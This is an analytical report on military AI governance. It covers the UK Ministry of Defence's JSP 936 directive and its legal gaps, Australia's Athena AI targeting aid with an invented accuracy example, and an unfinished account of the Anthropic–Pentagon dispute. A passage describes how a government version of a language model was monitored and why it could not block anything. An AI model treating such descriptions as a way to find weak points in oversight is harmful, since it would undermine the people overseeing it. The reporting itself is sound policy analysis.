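The US Defense Department's responsible AI toolkit is voluntary, but much of the British Ministry of Defence's guidance is compulsory for its staff. The guidance covers ethics at length and in practical terms, but it covers the law of armed conflict, which determines whether British forces may use a system, only very briefly. Companies mostly have to work out the legal requirements themselves.

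### Five principles and a compulsory directive

The ministry published five ethical principles for AI in 2022, in a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Two years later it turned them into instructions with Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), whose first part is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The principles are:

- Human-centricity: officials assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
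- Responsibility: identified humans answer for what the system does, and it is clear how they control it.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge act in advance against unexpected bias and harm, including any that appears when a system learns or moves to a new task.
- Reliability: the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

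The directive uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice. Its rules apply to all ministry staff who research, buy, test or use AI, from the first idea to disposal. They cover decision-support software as well as autonomous machines.

A project team starts with an ethical risk assessment, and the rating determines who must approve the project. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to a minister. Minor and moderate risks stay within the service or command running the project. The rating reflects the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended, so a team that overestimates its safeguards may send the project to someone too junior. During development, the team must analyse hazards, record where the data came from and test the system. Once the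 system is in use, staff must monitor its performance and surroundings, and stop using it if it causes severe harm.

The Ministry of Defence describes all this as "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply may record the risk and plan how they will do so, and they may tailor requirements that do not fit their system. Cost is one obstacle. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets have to cover training and technical assurance.

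### What one requirement asks of a supplier

On testing, the directive states that checks of an AI system "must include demonstration across the ODD including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the developers intend the system to work. Suppose a company offers software that finds military vehicles in drone video. Read with the neighbouring paragraphs, this sentence would lead the ministry to ask for:

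1. a written description of the ODD, covering the camera, altitude, terrain, weather and types of vehicle;
2. performance targets for those conditions, with an explanation of how tests will show that the software meets them;
3. separate data for training, testing and final verification, with the last set in the hands of an independent team and, where possible, collected separately;
4. results for ordinary scenes and difficult ones, such as a half-hidden lorry at dusk, and figures showing how much of the ODD the tests covered;
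5. evidence that the software behaves safely outside the ODD, for example by reporting doubt when it first sees snow;
6. repeat tests after every update, because retraining can damage abilities that the software already had.

The ministry's teams must also require suppliers to prove their competence and to justify their confidence in any third-party software they build on. As with the American principles, a company must provide this evidence only if officials write it into the contract. The directive also sets no figures, so the project team decides how many civilian vehicles the software may mislabel as military. The directive requires only that confidence in the result match the risk of failure. If the software replaces human analysts, the team can start from the analysts' existing performance targets.

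Even a good set of targets can be hard to verify. Engineers can trace each requirement of ordinary software to particular lines of code, but they often cannot do this when a system learns its behaviour from data. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of British military aircraft, warns that the resulting safety risks are difficult to quantify. A second part of JSP 936, the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, adds templates such as system cards, which record a system's risks and environment in one place. The law firm Burges Salmon concludes from these that suppliers need evidence about the whole system, not just the accuracy of its model.

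Ministry staff must also be able to judge that evidence. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2025 parliamentary inquiry found that AI expertise had limited reach into purchasing decisions, and officials cannot meaningfully apply the ministry's requirements when buying systems unless there are capable buyers. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, found a related problem in national security bodies, where suppliers needed stronger incentives to be open about their systems' features.

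### Whether human-centricity covers foreign civilians

The human-centricity principle covers foreign civilians. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to identify everyone a system affects, and its examples are "MOD personnel, civilians, targets of military action". It sets no nationality test, so a farmer living near a target in a foreign war counts, as does an enemy soldier. The team must assess the effects on each group and show that the benefits outweigh any harm. It should consider factors including physical safety, health, access to food and economic pressure, a longer list than the deaths, injuries and damage that a commander weighs under the law of armed conflict. The ministry also promises to apply Britain's legal and ethical framework to any AI it uses abroad.

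In practice, the farmer gets much less from this than the wording suggests. Officials write the assessment and other officials review it, but he cannot see or contest it. The directive requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect people's well-being, but the passage is mainly about reporting ethical concerns, and the details are in internal policies that the public version leaves out. One footnote goes further than its drafters can have intended, because it counts people affected by a system as "users", whom developers must involve in design and testing, with no exception for civilians in a future war zone.

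### Three paragraphs on law

The most detailed criticism of JSP 936 is in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026), an article in *Defence Studies*. Aurel Sari is a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, and Geraint Evans is an honorary professor there who has led AI development in the public and private sectors. They point out that the directive's chapter on law and ethics has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. In those three, the ministry affirms that the law applies, tells staff to take legal advice from the start of a project, and requires them to pass on any legal controls on a system's use. The chapter on assurance, which covers how the ministry satisfies itself that a system is good enough, does not mention the law.

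Companies have to get their own legal advice. *The UK's AI Principles*, a card from a discussion tool made with the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), repeats this instruction and names data handling and intellectual property as the main subjects. A company's lawyers can advise on those, but Sari and Evans object that no company can decide what the law of armed conflict requires of Britain, because that is the government's job. The Ministry of Defence listed "clarify requirements" among its actions for the AI industry in its 2022 strategy, but in May 2026 the handbook's section on legal governance was still unpublished.

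The gap matters because companies, which are not parties to the Geneva Conventions, have no general duty to design products that comply with the law of armed conflict. British law does make it a crime for anyone to help commit a grave breach of the Conventions, and the government refuses export licences where there is a clear risk of serious violations. But Sari and Evans explain that these rules concern how a system is used and have little effect on its design. Article 36 review comes closest to regulating design, but it does not apply to a company developing a weapon independently of the government. A company can therefore work for years on a product that British forces could not lawfully use.

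This was less of a problem when the ministry decided what it needed and then looked for someone to build it. Its lawyers first reviewed a project at the "initial gate", when the ministry committed money to it. Many AI companies now develop products before the ministry asks for them. Helsing, founded in 2021, used venture capital to develop a decision-support platform and a strike drone, and Anduril advertises that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". The government encourages such firms. In July 2025 it launched UK Defence Innovation, with a budget of £400 million a year, to give companies a simpler way into defence work. The ministry has also set up an online AI Model Arena where suppliers can test their models on defence tasks. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

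If lawyers find a serious problem in a finished product, the ministry can pay for a redesign, restrict the product's use until it has little value, or abandon it. Sari and Evans fear that the ministry will be tempted to read the law loosely instead, especially if troops need the system urgently. Commercial incentives could help, since a system that the ministry cannot lawfully use should be hard to sell. But most British AI companies are small and lack access to specialists in the law of armed conflict, and their investors reward speed. Larger firms word their commitments carefully. Palantir, for example, accepts responsibility for ensuring that its products are "informed" by its customers' obligations under the law of armed conflict, which is weaker than promising that the products will comply.

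Sari and Evans give no example of a British system that the ministry had to redesign or abandon for legal reasons, so this part of their argument is a prediction. The prediction is plausible because it follows the same logic as Goussac and Boulanin's warning about retrofitting ethical principles, and legal defects are less negotiable than ethical ones.

### Why the law is hard to turn into requirements

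The ministry could not close the gap by copying the law into its tenders. Many of the rules are deliberately general, because their drafters knew that war is unpredictable. Two of them, for example, contain no number that an engineer could design to. The first requires an attacker to give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. It does not define "effective" or specify how badly an attack must affect civilians before the duty applies, or which circumstances excuse an attacker from giving warning. The second forbids soldiers to attack a wounded enemy who has stopped fighting, and the test is whether a reasonable fighter in the same situation would think that he had stopped.

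States and legal scholars also disagree about what some rules mean. For instance, some count only weapons as a "means" of attack, while others include the equipment a weapon needs to work. A supplier that sells to several armed forces may face different interpretations of the same rule.

The technology makes this harder. Officers use AI to make judgments for them, some factual ("this is a lorry") and some legal ("this lorry is a lawful target"), but they remain responsible for both. If even the developers can't explain how a system reached its answer, an officer has difficulty telling whether the system took account of what the law requires. Performance can also collapse when conditions differ from the training data or when an enemy works out how to deceive the system. A general legal standard for military AI would give little guidance, because it would have to cover everything from software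 that schedules vehicle repairs, which probably raises no question under the law of armed conflict, to software that nominates targets, which raises many.

### A commander, a recommendation and a strike

Sari and Evans illustrate the difficulty with a fictional case from Dstl's discussion tool. An AI system processes battlefield data and recommends decisions to a commander, which frees several staff officers for other work. The commander launches an urgent strike on its recommendation. The system's data or analysis about civilian movements turns out to be flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. Sari and Evans assume an international war, so that Additional Protocol I applies, and ask what the commander expected.

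If a commander expected no civilian casualties because the system indicated that no civilians were present, proportionality is irrelevant, because that rule concerns the harm an attacker expects, not the harm that results. German federal prosecutors took this view in 2010 in the case of an officer investigated over an attack that killed civilians at Kunduz in Afghanistan. Such a commander is judged instead on whether they did everything feasible to verify the target. The law sets no single level of certainty, and a headquarters that chooses when and where to attack has to be surer than a patrol returning fire in an ambush.

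For the system to do the verification, someone has to express "sure enough" as a number. Sari and Evans note that there is no agreement on whether high certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98, and no developer can list every situation in which the figure should change. The commander's staff could check the recommendation themselves, but then the decision would take as long as it would without the system. A commander who trusts the recommendation without a numerical threshold or a staff check is, in their words, doing "no better than flipping a coin", and the attack may be unlawfully indiscriminate.

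If the commander did expect some civilian casualties, but the flawed analysis made the number look acceptable, proportionality applies. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so different commanders can reasonably reach different answers. A program might estimate how many people are in a building, but Sari and Evans think commanders could leave the whole comparison to it only if they had absolute confidence in it or had reviewed and accepted its exact reasoning.

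They also conclude that this system is not a weapon, or a means or method of attack, because a human decides what to do with its advice. If other units automatically struck whatever it nominated, it could count as a method of attack. On their analysis, the advisory version therefore falls outside mandatory Article 36 review, even though its errors can kill just as many people.

Their analysis suggests a rough division between what the ministry could specify and what it would have to leave to the commander:

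| Question for the commander | What a requirement could fix | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Are civilians present? | How often the system may miss people in stated conditions | How much certainty this particular attack needs |
| Is this person a lawful target? | How well it recognises uniforms, weapons and clear signs of surrender | Whether a wounded fighter has stopped fighting |
| Have we done everything feasible to check? | Whether it displays its sources, doubts and missing data | What else the staff could have found out in the time available |
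| Is the expected harm excessive? | How accurately it estimates the number of people at risk | Whether the military advantage justifies that number |

Dstl's commentary suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had emphasised the limits of its data. Sari and Evans agree that designers should include such warnings, but they object to the commentary calling the deaths a "tragic outcome". They argue that a commander who relied on the system without good reason to trust it broke the law, whatever the system displayed. They think the commentary obscures this by treating the question as an ethical one about whether the commander or the developers are responsible.

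### The ministry's position and the case for vague rules

The Ministry of Defence refuses to publish a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, and that developers could modify almost any concept until humans have meaningful control over it. The ministry already has legal procedures, and the directive makes early legal advice compulsory. Counting paragraphs is a crude measure of attention to the law, since one compulsory instruction can matter more than ten pages of discussion. Some of the ethical requirements also help people comply with the law. A commander with good test results for local conditions has better grounds for relying on a recommendation, and teams must tell users about a model's known errors and weaknesses.

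The ministry's reply is less convincing when applied to the fictional strike. The three provisions that would have helped the commander most are a measure of uncertainty with each output, identification of other sources of information, and a check by an expert when AI supports a risky decision. All three are "should" provisions, which are recommended but not required, so a team could buy the system in the story without any of them. Sari and Evans want the ministry to settle its own reading of the law, turn it into performance expectations for particular uses, and give companies someone to talk to. They do not ask for a list, so the ministry's argument against one does not address their proposal. The ministry's team for reviewing new weapons would be the natural contact for companies, but it has no mandate to deal with those outside the existing supplier base and already has too much to do.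 Sari and Evans acknowledge that the ministry is drafting a framework of legal principles and revising its manual on the law of armed conflict.

Another objection is that the law is vague for good reason and the ministry should leave it that way. Sari and Evans largely make this argument themselves when they explain that open wording lets one rule work in very different situations. If the ministry required 90 per cent certainty before every attack, an ambushed patrol might be unable to defend itself, while a headquarters with three days to plan could stop checking once its software showed 90 per cent. Building a fixed threshold into software would also give commanders an excuse not to use their own judgement.

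This is a strong argument against writing legal conclusions into software, but not against specifying the facts and warnings that a system provides, as in the middle column of the table. Leaving a detector's error rate unknown does not give a commander more freedom to judge. Recognition of protected sites such as hospitals, a feature of the Australian company Athena AI's targeting aid, could also be a measurable requirement. The ministry might have good reason to keep some thresholds secret, because an enemy could exploit them, but it could still give them to suppliers in confidence.

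Ethical guidance without legal guidance can also make people question whether a lawful act needs further justification. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants. Sari and Evans ask whether human-centricity now requires a separate ethical justification for killing a combatant when AI is involved, since the directive tells teams to weigh the effects even on targets. Another paragraph of the directive distinguishes harmful effects from intended military ones, which suggests that no separate justification is required, but a supplier could reasonably be unsure.

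### Palantir, the Digital Targeting Web and procurement reform

The ministry is buying a lot of software that resembles the fictional system. In September 2025 the government announced a strategic partnership with Palantir, under which up to £750 million would go into AI-enabled technology. It is also spending more than £1 billion on the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors, platforms and weapons so that forces can make and carry out targeting decisions faster. British forces are testing Helsing's software and drones as part of the programme. On Sari and Evans's analysis, an application in the web would probably need Article 36 review if it sent targets straight to a weapon, but not if it only advised an officer.

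In December 2025 the ministry gave Palantir a further three-year contract worth £240 million, using a defence and security exemption to avoid a competition. TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal* quotes the contract's purpose as data analytics for "critical strategic, tactical and live operational decision making". The contract therefore falls under JSP 936, at least where the analytics use AI. The Week's *Palantir's growing influence on the British state* cites a Financial Times report that the contract is believed to be worth three times as much as its 2022 predecessor.

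Any ethical terms in the ministry's £240 million contract with Palantir are not public. The Procurement Act 2023 gives departments 90 days to publish a contract or state that they are withholding it for security or commercial reasons. Amin (2026) reports in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* that the ministry did neither. It published a note offering a redacted copy on request, and later blamed an administrative error. In a newsletter article, *The £240 Million Black Hole*, Netherton (2026) claims to describe a leaked copy with the price and all the schedules blacked out, but the article is hard to verify. The terms it mentions concern security clearance and contact with the media. Even if the description is accurate, the redacted schedules could contain ethical or legal requirements.

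Palantir has also helped shape the rules under which it sells. Amin and Geoghegan (2026) used freedom of information requests to show in *Revealed* that the company led a closed-door review of how the ministry buys software. Palantir's British head presented the results to a defence minister in February 2026. The review recommended less paperwork, lighter scrutiny of new deals and the expansion of existing contracts without new competitions. The ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright and later reported significant progress on carrying them out. *Did arms firms help shape MoD spending rules while Palantir secured £240m* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, reports that BAE Systems and other defence firms also influenced the procurement rules.

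Suppliers often know best where purchasing wastes time, and these reforms do not repeal JSP 936. But expanding a contract without new competition gives officials one less occasion to write ethical and legal requirements into the terms. For AI developed outside Britain, JSP 936 requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer for the service or command concerned to be satisfied that it meets the ministry's ethical policy. The process includes a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance, so if the ministry has followed its rules, it should hold one for any AI in the contract that Palantir developed abroad. The directive does not oblige the ministry to publish the statement.

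## Athena AI in Australia: legal protections built into a targeting aid

The British Ministry of Defence mostly leaves companies to work out what the law of armed conflict requires of their products. Athena AI, a small company in Brisbane, tried to do this from the start, with government funding and help from lawyers and ethicists. Its software, also called Athena AI, warns soldiers when a person or object in view is one they must not attack. Most of the people it could protect are foreigners, because Australian forces fight abroad. The protection is built into the software, but it is much harder to establish whether the Australian Department of Defence ever required it in a contract.

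### What the software recognises

Athena AI is a decision-support system built around a classifier, a program that sorts what a camera picks up into categories. It looks for non-combatants, signs of surrender, signs of injury and protected symbols such as the red cross, and alerts the operator when it finds one. According to the engineering magazine Create, the system can also compile a "no-strike" list of sites that forces must not attack, and monitor a hospital for changes in the scene around it.

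*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a case study of the project, gives the example of an attack on a vehicle driving through a built-up area. As the vehicle moves, the likely point of impact moves with it, and different people and buildings come within range of the blast. The software labels what it detects and displays its confidence in each label and the probability of blast damage. A human then decides whether to attack and bears the legal responsibility. In the version the paper describes, the alert is advisory, and the operator can overrule it.

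Athena AI's designers were concerned with soldiers missing signs that civilians were present, or taking civilians for fighters. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which armed forces harmed civilians, most of them through human errors of this kind. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, although it had reported its location and displayed a red crescent.

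Software isn't affected by fatigue, so it could plausibly prevent some of these errors, but only if it can detect the emblem. Dust or darkness may hide the emblem, a coloured symbol may not stand out on an infrared sensor, and a medical team may be working in an unmarked tent.

### The method and its three tools

Athena AI was developed alongside a broader attempt to make military AI ethical. In mid-2019, 104 people from 45 organisations attended a three-day workshop in Canberra organised by the air force, the defence department's research arm (the Defence Science and Technology Group) and Trusted Autonomous Systems, a government-funded research centre. Devitt, Gan and colleagues wrote up the results in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2020), whose title the later case study borrowed. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report the following February as the findings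 of a workshop, not as policy.

Participants posted hypotheses about what military AI ought to do on an online platform, attached evidence and rated one another's contributions. Kate Devitt, the lead author, was chief executive of the company that licensed the platform, which she declared. The organisers sorted the results into five "facets", each with a question:

- Responsibility: who is responsible for the AI?
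- Governance: how do people control it?
- Trust: what would justify trusting it?
- Law: how can forces use it lawfully?
- Traceability: what record is there of its actions?

Participants had noticed that published lists of AI principles can contradict each other and achieve little without a procedure for applying them. For this reason, the facets are deliberately not principles, and the organisers supplied three tools.

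A project team uses the checklist to describe the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how the AI will work with its operators and how the team will prevent misuse. The team also brings in outside experts and tests the result. It uses the ethical risk matrix to assign each risk an action, a timetable and a named person. The contractor would also write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan for projects above an unspecified level of ethical risk.

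The assurance plan could have made ethics part of contracts. Devitt and her co-authors drafted it as a data item description, a form that specifies what a contractor's document must contain. The contractor would have to identify its legal and ethical experts, the design milestones at which it would run legal and ethical tests, and how it would supervise subcontractors. Officials could use the answers in an Article 36 review, which Australia must carry out as a party to Additional Protocol I. But the contractor would only be describing its own plan. The form sets no limit on errors, so a company could fill in every heading and still deliver software that misses half the hospitals it should find.

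The department does not appear to have made the plan a standard contract deliverable, though an individual contract could contain one without the public knowing. The published version is a draft, marked as not an official Defence document, that had to go out for comment before anyone considered it for contracts. It refers contractors to an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" with a row of Xs in place of the document number. The Defence Science and Technology Group later described the whole method as "a research publication". In 2022 Roberson and her co-authors were still calling for mandates on ethical design in acquisition and testing.

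In a second trial of the method, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2021) applied it to a tactical command system that existed only as a concept, and worked through seven hypothetical risk scenarios. They recommended more tools for practitioners and a comprehensive set of definitions.

### The 2022 case study

Athena AI was a more demanding trial because it involved writing software. The project began in 2018, with "improved ethical decision making" as one of its technical measures of success. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which soldiers face hard decisions with limited intelligence. Lawyers, ethicists and human factors specialists then discussed how software might help soldiers follow the law and their rules of engagement, and how this could be coded. These discussions led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months to account for the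 software's performance and any changes in the law. The team also kept an ethical risk matrix and revisited it at every milestone.

Roberson and colleagues report encouraging early outcomes. For example, the team can trace each neural network back to its training data and test results. Roberson and colleagues also write that the project created a genuine culture of attention to ethics. This evidence is about how carefully the team worked. They give no error rates for the software, so a reader cannot tell how many hospitals or surrendering soldiers it misses.

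The authors were also assessing their own project. Stephen Bornstein founded the company, and four of the six authors worked for Trusted Autonomous Systems, which helped design the software's ethical and legal support and through which the government funded the research. Two of those four, Devitt and Jason Scholz, had co-written the method, and Bornstein is listed as a contributor to it. Some of the method's tools came from the Athena project, so it is not surprising that the project could use them. The article is a useful account of how to build such a system but weak evidence that the method works.

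### Tests and a new owner

In *Eyes at the Edge*, a 2025 interview in Inside Unmanned Systems, Bornstein said the Defence Science and Technology Group had assessed the system in a targeting exercise where civilians and protected people changed roles. He said it led to "both faster and more lawful decisions". The interview contains no figures, and the department does not appear to have published the assessment.

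Other researchers got a less favorable result when they tested an imitation of the product. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play the gunner of a remotely operated weapon. Each watched 12 short clips of a stranger who might be holding, for example, a rifle or a camera, and chose whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that mimicked Athena AI's, and some of those labels were deliberately wrong.

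The labels made no detectable difference, whether they were right or wrong. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw for themselves. Dobos and colleagues warn against assuming that the same would happen in battle, and a gunner watching one person probably needs less help than an analyst watching several video feeds. Still, the result suggests that buyers should test the software both on its own and with soldiers using it.

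Business News Australia's *SightLine Applications in strategic US defence play by acquiring Brisbane's Athena AI* reports that SightLine, a video-processing company in Oregon, had bought the company by April 2025 for an undisclosed sum and made Bornstein its chief product officer. The technology already had uses beyond warning about protected sites. A 2023 product sheet from Athena AI mentions planning Article 36 reviews for "sensor to shooter links", and by the time of the sale the technology's applications included fire control and defence against drones.

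Bornstein still says that humans must authorise attacks, and describes a "wave-off" function for cases such as a civilian entering the strike radius. But similar technology can find a red crescent on a roof or a tank under a tree, and the new owner decides which capabilities to develop and sell. Unless a contract requires the protective functions, an army could buy the target detector without them.

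### A 99 per cent accuracy requirement: an invented example

An army that wanted to require those functions would have to specify how well they must work. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the software gets right, can be a badly misleading measure. The numbers below are invented and do not describe Athena AI.

Suppose a tender asks for software that flags protected buildings in aerial images with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The test area has 10,000 buildings, of which 50 are protected. System A never flags anything, so it is wrong about those 50 and right about the other 9,950. System B finds 49 of the 50 but also flags 4 per cent of the ordinary buildings, which is 398, so it is right about 49 + 9,552 = 9,601 buildings.

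| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Protected buildings found | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Ordinary buildings wrongly flagged | 0 of 9,950 | 398 of 9,950 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Requirement: at least 99% accurate | Passes | Fails |
| Requirement: misses at most 2% of protected buildings | Fails | Passes |
| Requirement: wrongly flags at most 5% of ordinary buildings | Passes | Passes |

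System A is useless, but it passes the accuracy requirement because protected buildings are so rare that ignoring them hardly affects the score. With separate limits on missed sites and false alarms, system A fails and system B meets both limits.

The test also needs to include enough protected buildings. If a system misses one of 50, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 2 per cent, the system would have to find about 150 without missing any.

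Statistics cannot determine the right limits. Suppose a more cautious setting of system B finds all 50 protected buildings but wrongly flags 900 ordinary ones. An official who insists on that setting accepts 502 more false alarms to avoid missing one hospital. Missing a hospital endangers patients and staff, but a false alarm can make soldiers hesitate when someone is shooting at them from a building they could lawfully attack. Operators may also learn to ignore the warnings if too many are false, and even at the original setting only about one in nine of system B's alerts is correct.

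This is a moral decision because the official is choosing how much risk to shift between soldiers, who belong to the buying state, and patients, who usually do not. Engineers can report the consequences of each setting, but someone who answers for the risk to both groups should choose the setting.

### Training data and people elsewhere

A single miss rate can hide large differences between places. Classifiers learn from examples, and Devitt notes in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) that databases of military objects contain far less data than those of ordinary things such as dogs. A developer short of images may use whatever is available, perhaps from its own country or an earlier war.

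To extend the invented example, suppose a larger test includes 1,000 protected buildings, with 900 in a region that resembles the software's training images and 100 in a region with unfamiliar architecture. The software misses 1 per cent of the first group (nine buildings) and 20 per cent of the second (20 buildings). Its overall miss rate of 2.9 per cent meets a 3 per cent limit, although it is 20 times as likely to miss a hospital in the unfamiliar region as one in the familiar region.

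SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains how such differences could harm people. A system may mistake civilians or civilian buildings for lawful targets. For instance, if it relies on a building's shape and materials, it can misclassify buildings in an unfamiliar local style, and it may mistake religious activity around a building for enemy activity. A system may also miss people entirely, such as wheelchair users who were absent from its training images, or communities with few phones if it uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present.

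Surrender is particularly hard for software like Athena AI to recognise. A system that has learned only raised arms could miss local ways of surrendering, and there are few images of surrender to train on. Data from before a war can also go out of date. For example, the share of people with disabilities may rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict.

SIPRI's researchers relied on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. They can therefore explain how these errors would arise, but not how common they are. The Athena case study doesn't establish how common they are in that product either. It reports that the company balanced its data to minimise bias, but does not say which countries the data came from.

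When an army fights abroad, the people least like those in the training data will often be foreigners. A buyer could set separate error limits for each region where it expects to use the system, and test it with local images. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, though it is unclear how many states would insist on this. Collecting local data, however, may require more surveillance of the population the system is supposed to protect, most of whom would be non-citizens.

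### What a list of protected objects leaves out

Even a perfect detector of protected objects would cover only part of the law, because it could not determine whether an attack is proportionate. A block of flats beside an enemy command post has no emblem, and the number of residents and the importance of the post can both change within hours. Fighters can also misuse emblems. Devitt, Gan and colleagues mention some in Iraq and Afghanistan who used ambulances as car bombs.

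The defence of Athena AI is that it was never meant to make this comparison. Its designers started from "minimally just AI", an idea Scholz had developed with the ethicist Jai Galliott. A minimally just system deals only with what is clearly impermissible, such as an attack on a hospital marked with a red cross. It leaves harder questions to people, though it can help them by counting the people in view or estimating blast damage. As with the British requirements, the law's open wording leaves the final weighing to a commander.

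*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* turns proportionality into a score. In its 2025 simulation, the score was positive for only 44 per cent of the mission, so the model's output was to delay, replan or abort the attack. However, the modellers chose many of the inputs themselves, including starting values of 0.50 for the human operator and 0.40 for the AI. There is also no agreed correct answer to check such a score against.

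Industry can be more cautious. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), from the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, includes proportionality among its design principles but keeps a human as the "final and sole decision-maker".

The defence is persuasive as long as operators understand how little the software checks. An alert is a good reason to stop and look again, but an attack can still be unlawful when no alert appears, and a busy operator could easily treat the lack of one as permission. A buyer could require the display to list the checks the software has not made, and then test whether operators heed the list.

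## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's two prohibitions

Armies could choose whether to buy Athena AI's warning features. Anthropic, by contrast, would supply its language model, Claude, to the US Defense Department only if the department accepted two prohibitions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. The department refused, ordered Claude off its systems and defended that decision in two courts, which reached opposite results under different statutes.

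The most detailed public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin wrote it from the department's records and sworn statements by both sides, and the parties did not contest most of the facts in it.

### The agreement and the exceptions for government

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department's central AI office signed a two-year prototype agreement with the company for up to $200 million.

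Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave in line with human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker version of the second safeguard. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Lin called the usage policy for defence work "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

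The policy for government customers was also looser than the commercial one. In 2024 Anthropic said it would make exceptions for selected agencies, and gave legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence as its main example. It initially kept its general bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the version that the department's platform partners had accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the company also permitted weapons development. The two prohibitions stayed in the policy throughout.

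### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", a few months before Hegseth's January memorandum made similar language general policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December until 4 March.

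Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about US persons than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He presented both arguments as based on knowledge of how the models fail, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

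An incident in January added to the department's doubts. An Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic itself submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the American capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin found nothing in the department's records showing whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or the morality of the operation. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to it. Michael still cited the questions as a reason for distrust.

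Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut its products out of the department's systems and contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

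Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this boycott.

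Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them the next day. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei a revised contract with the message "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to extend the ban to current and future contracts with defence companies.

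### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. One statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about hacked and counterfeit equipment from foreign suppliers. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The government had rarely used either, and an early analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers.

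| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
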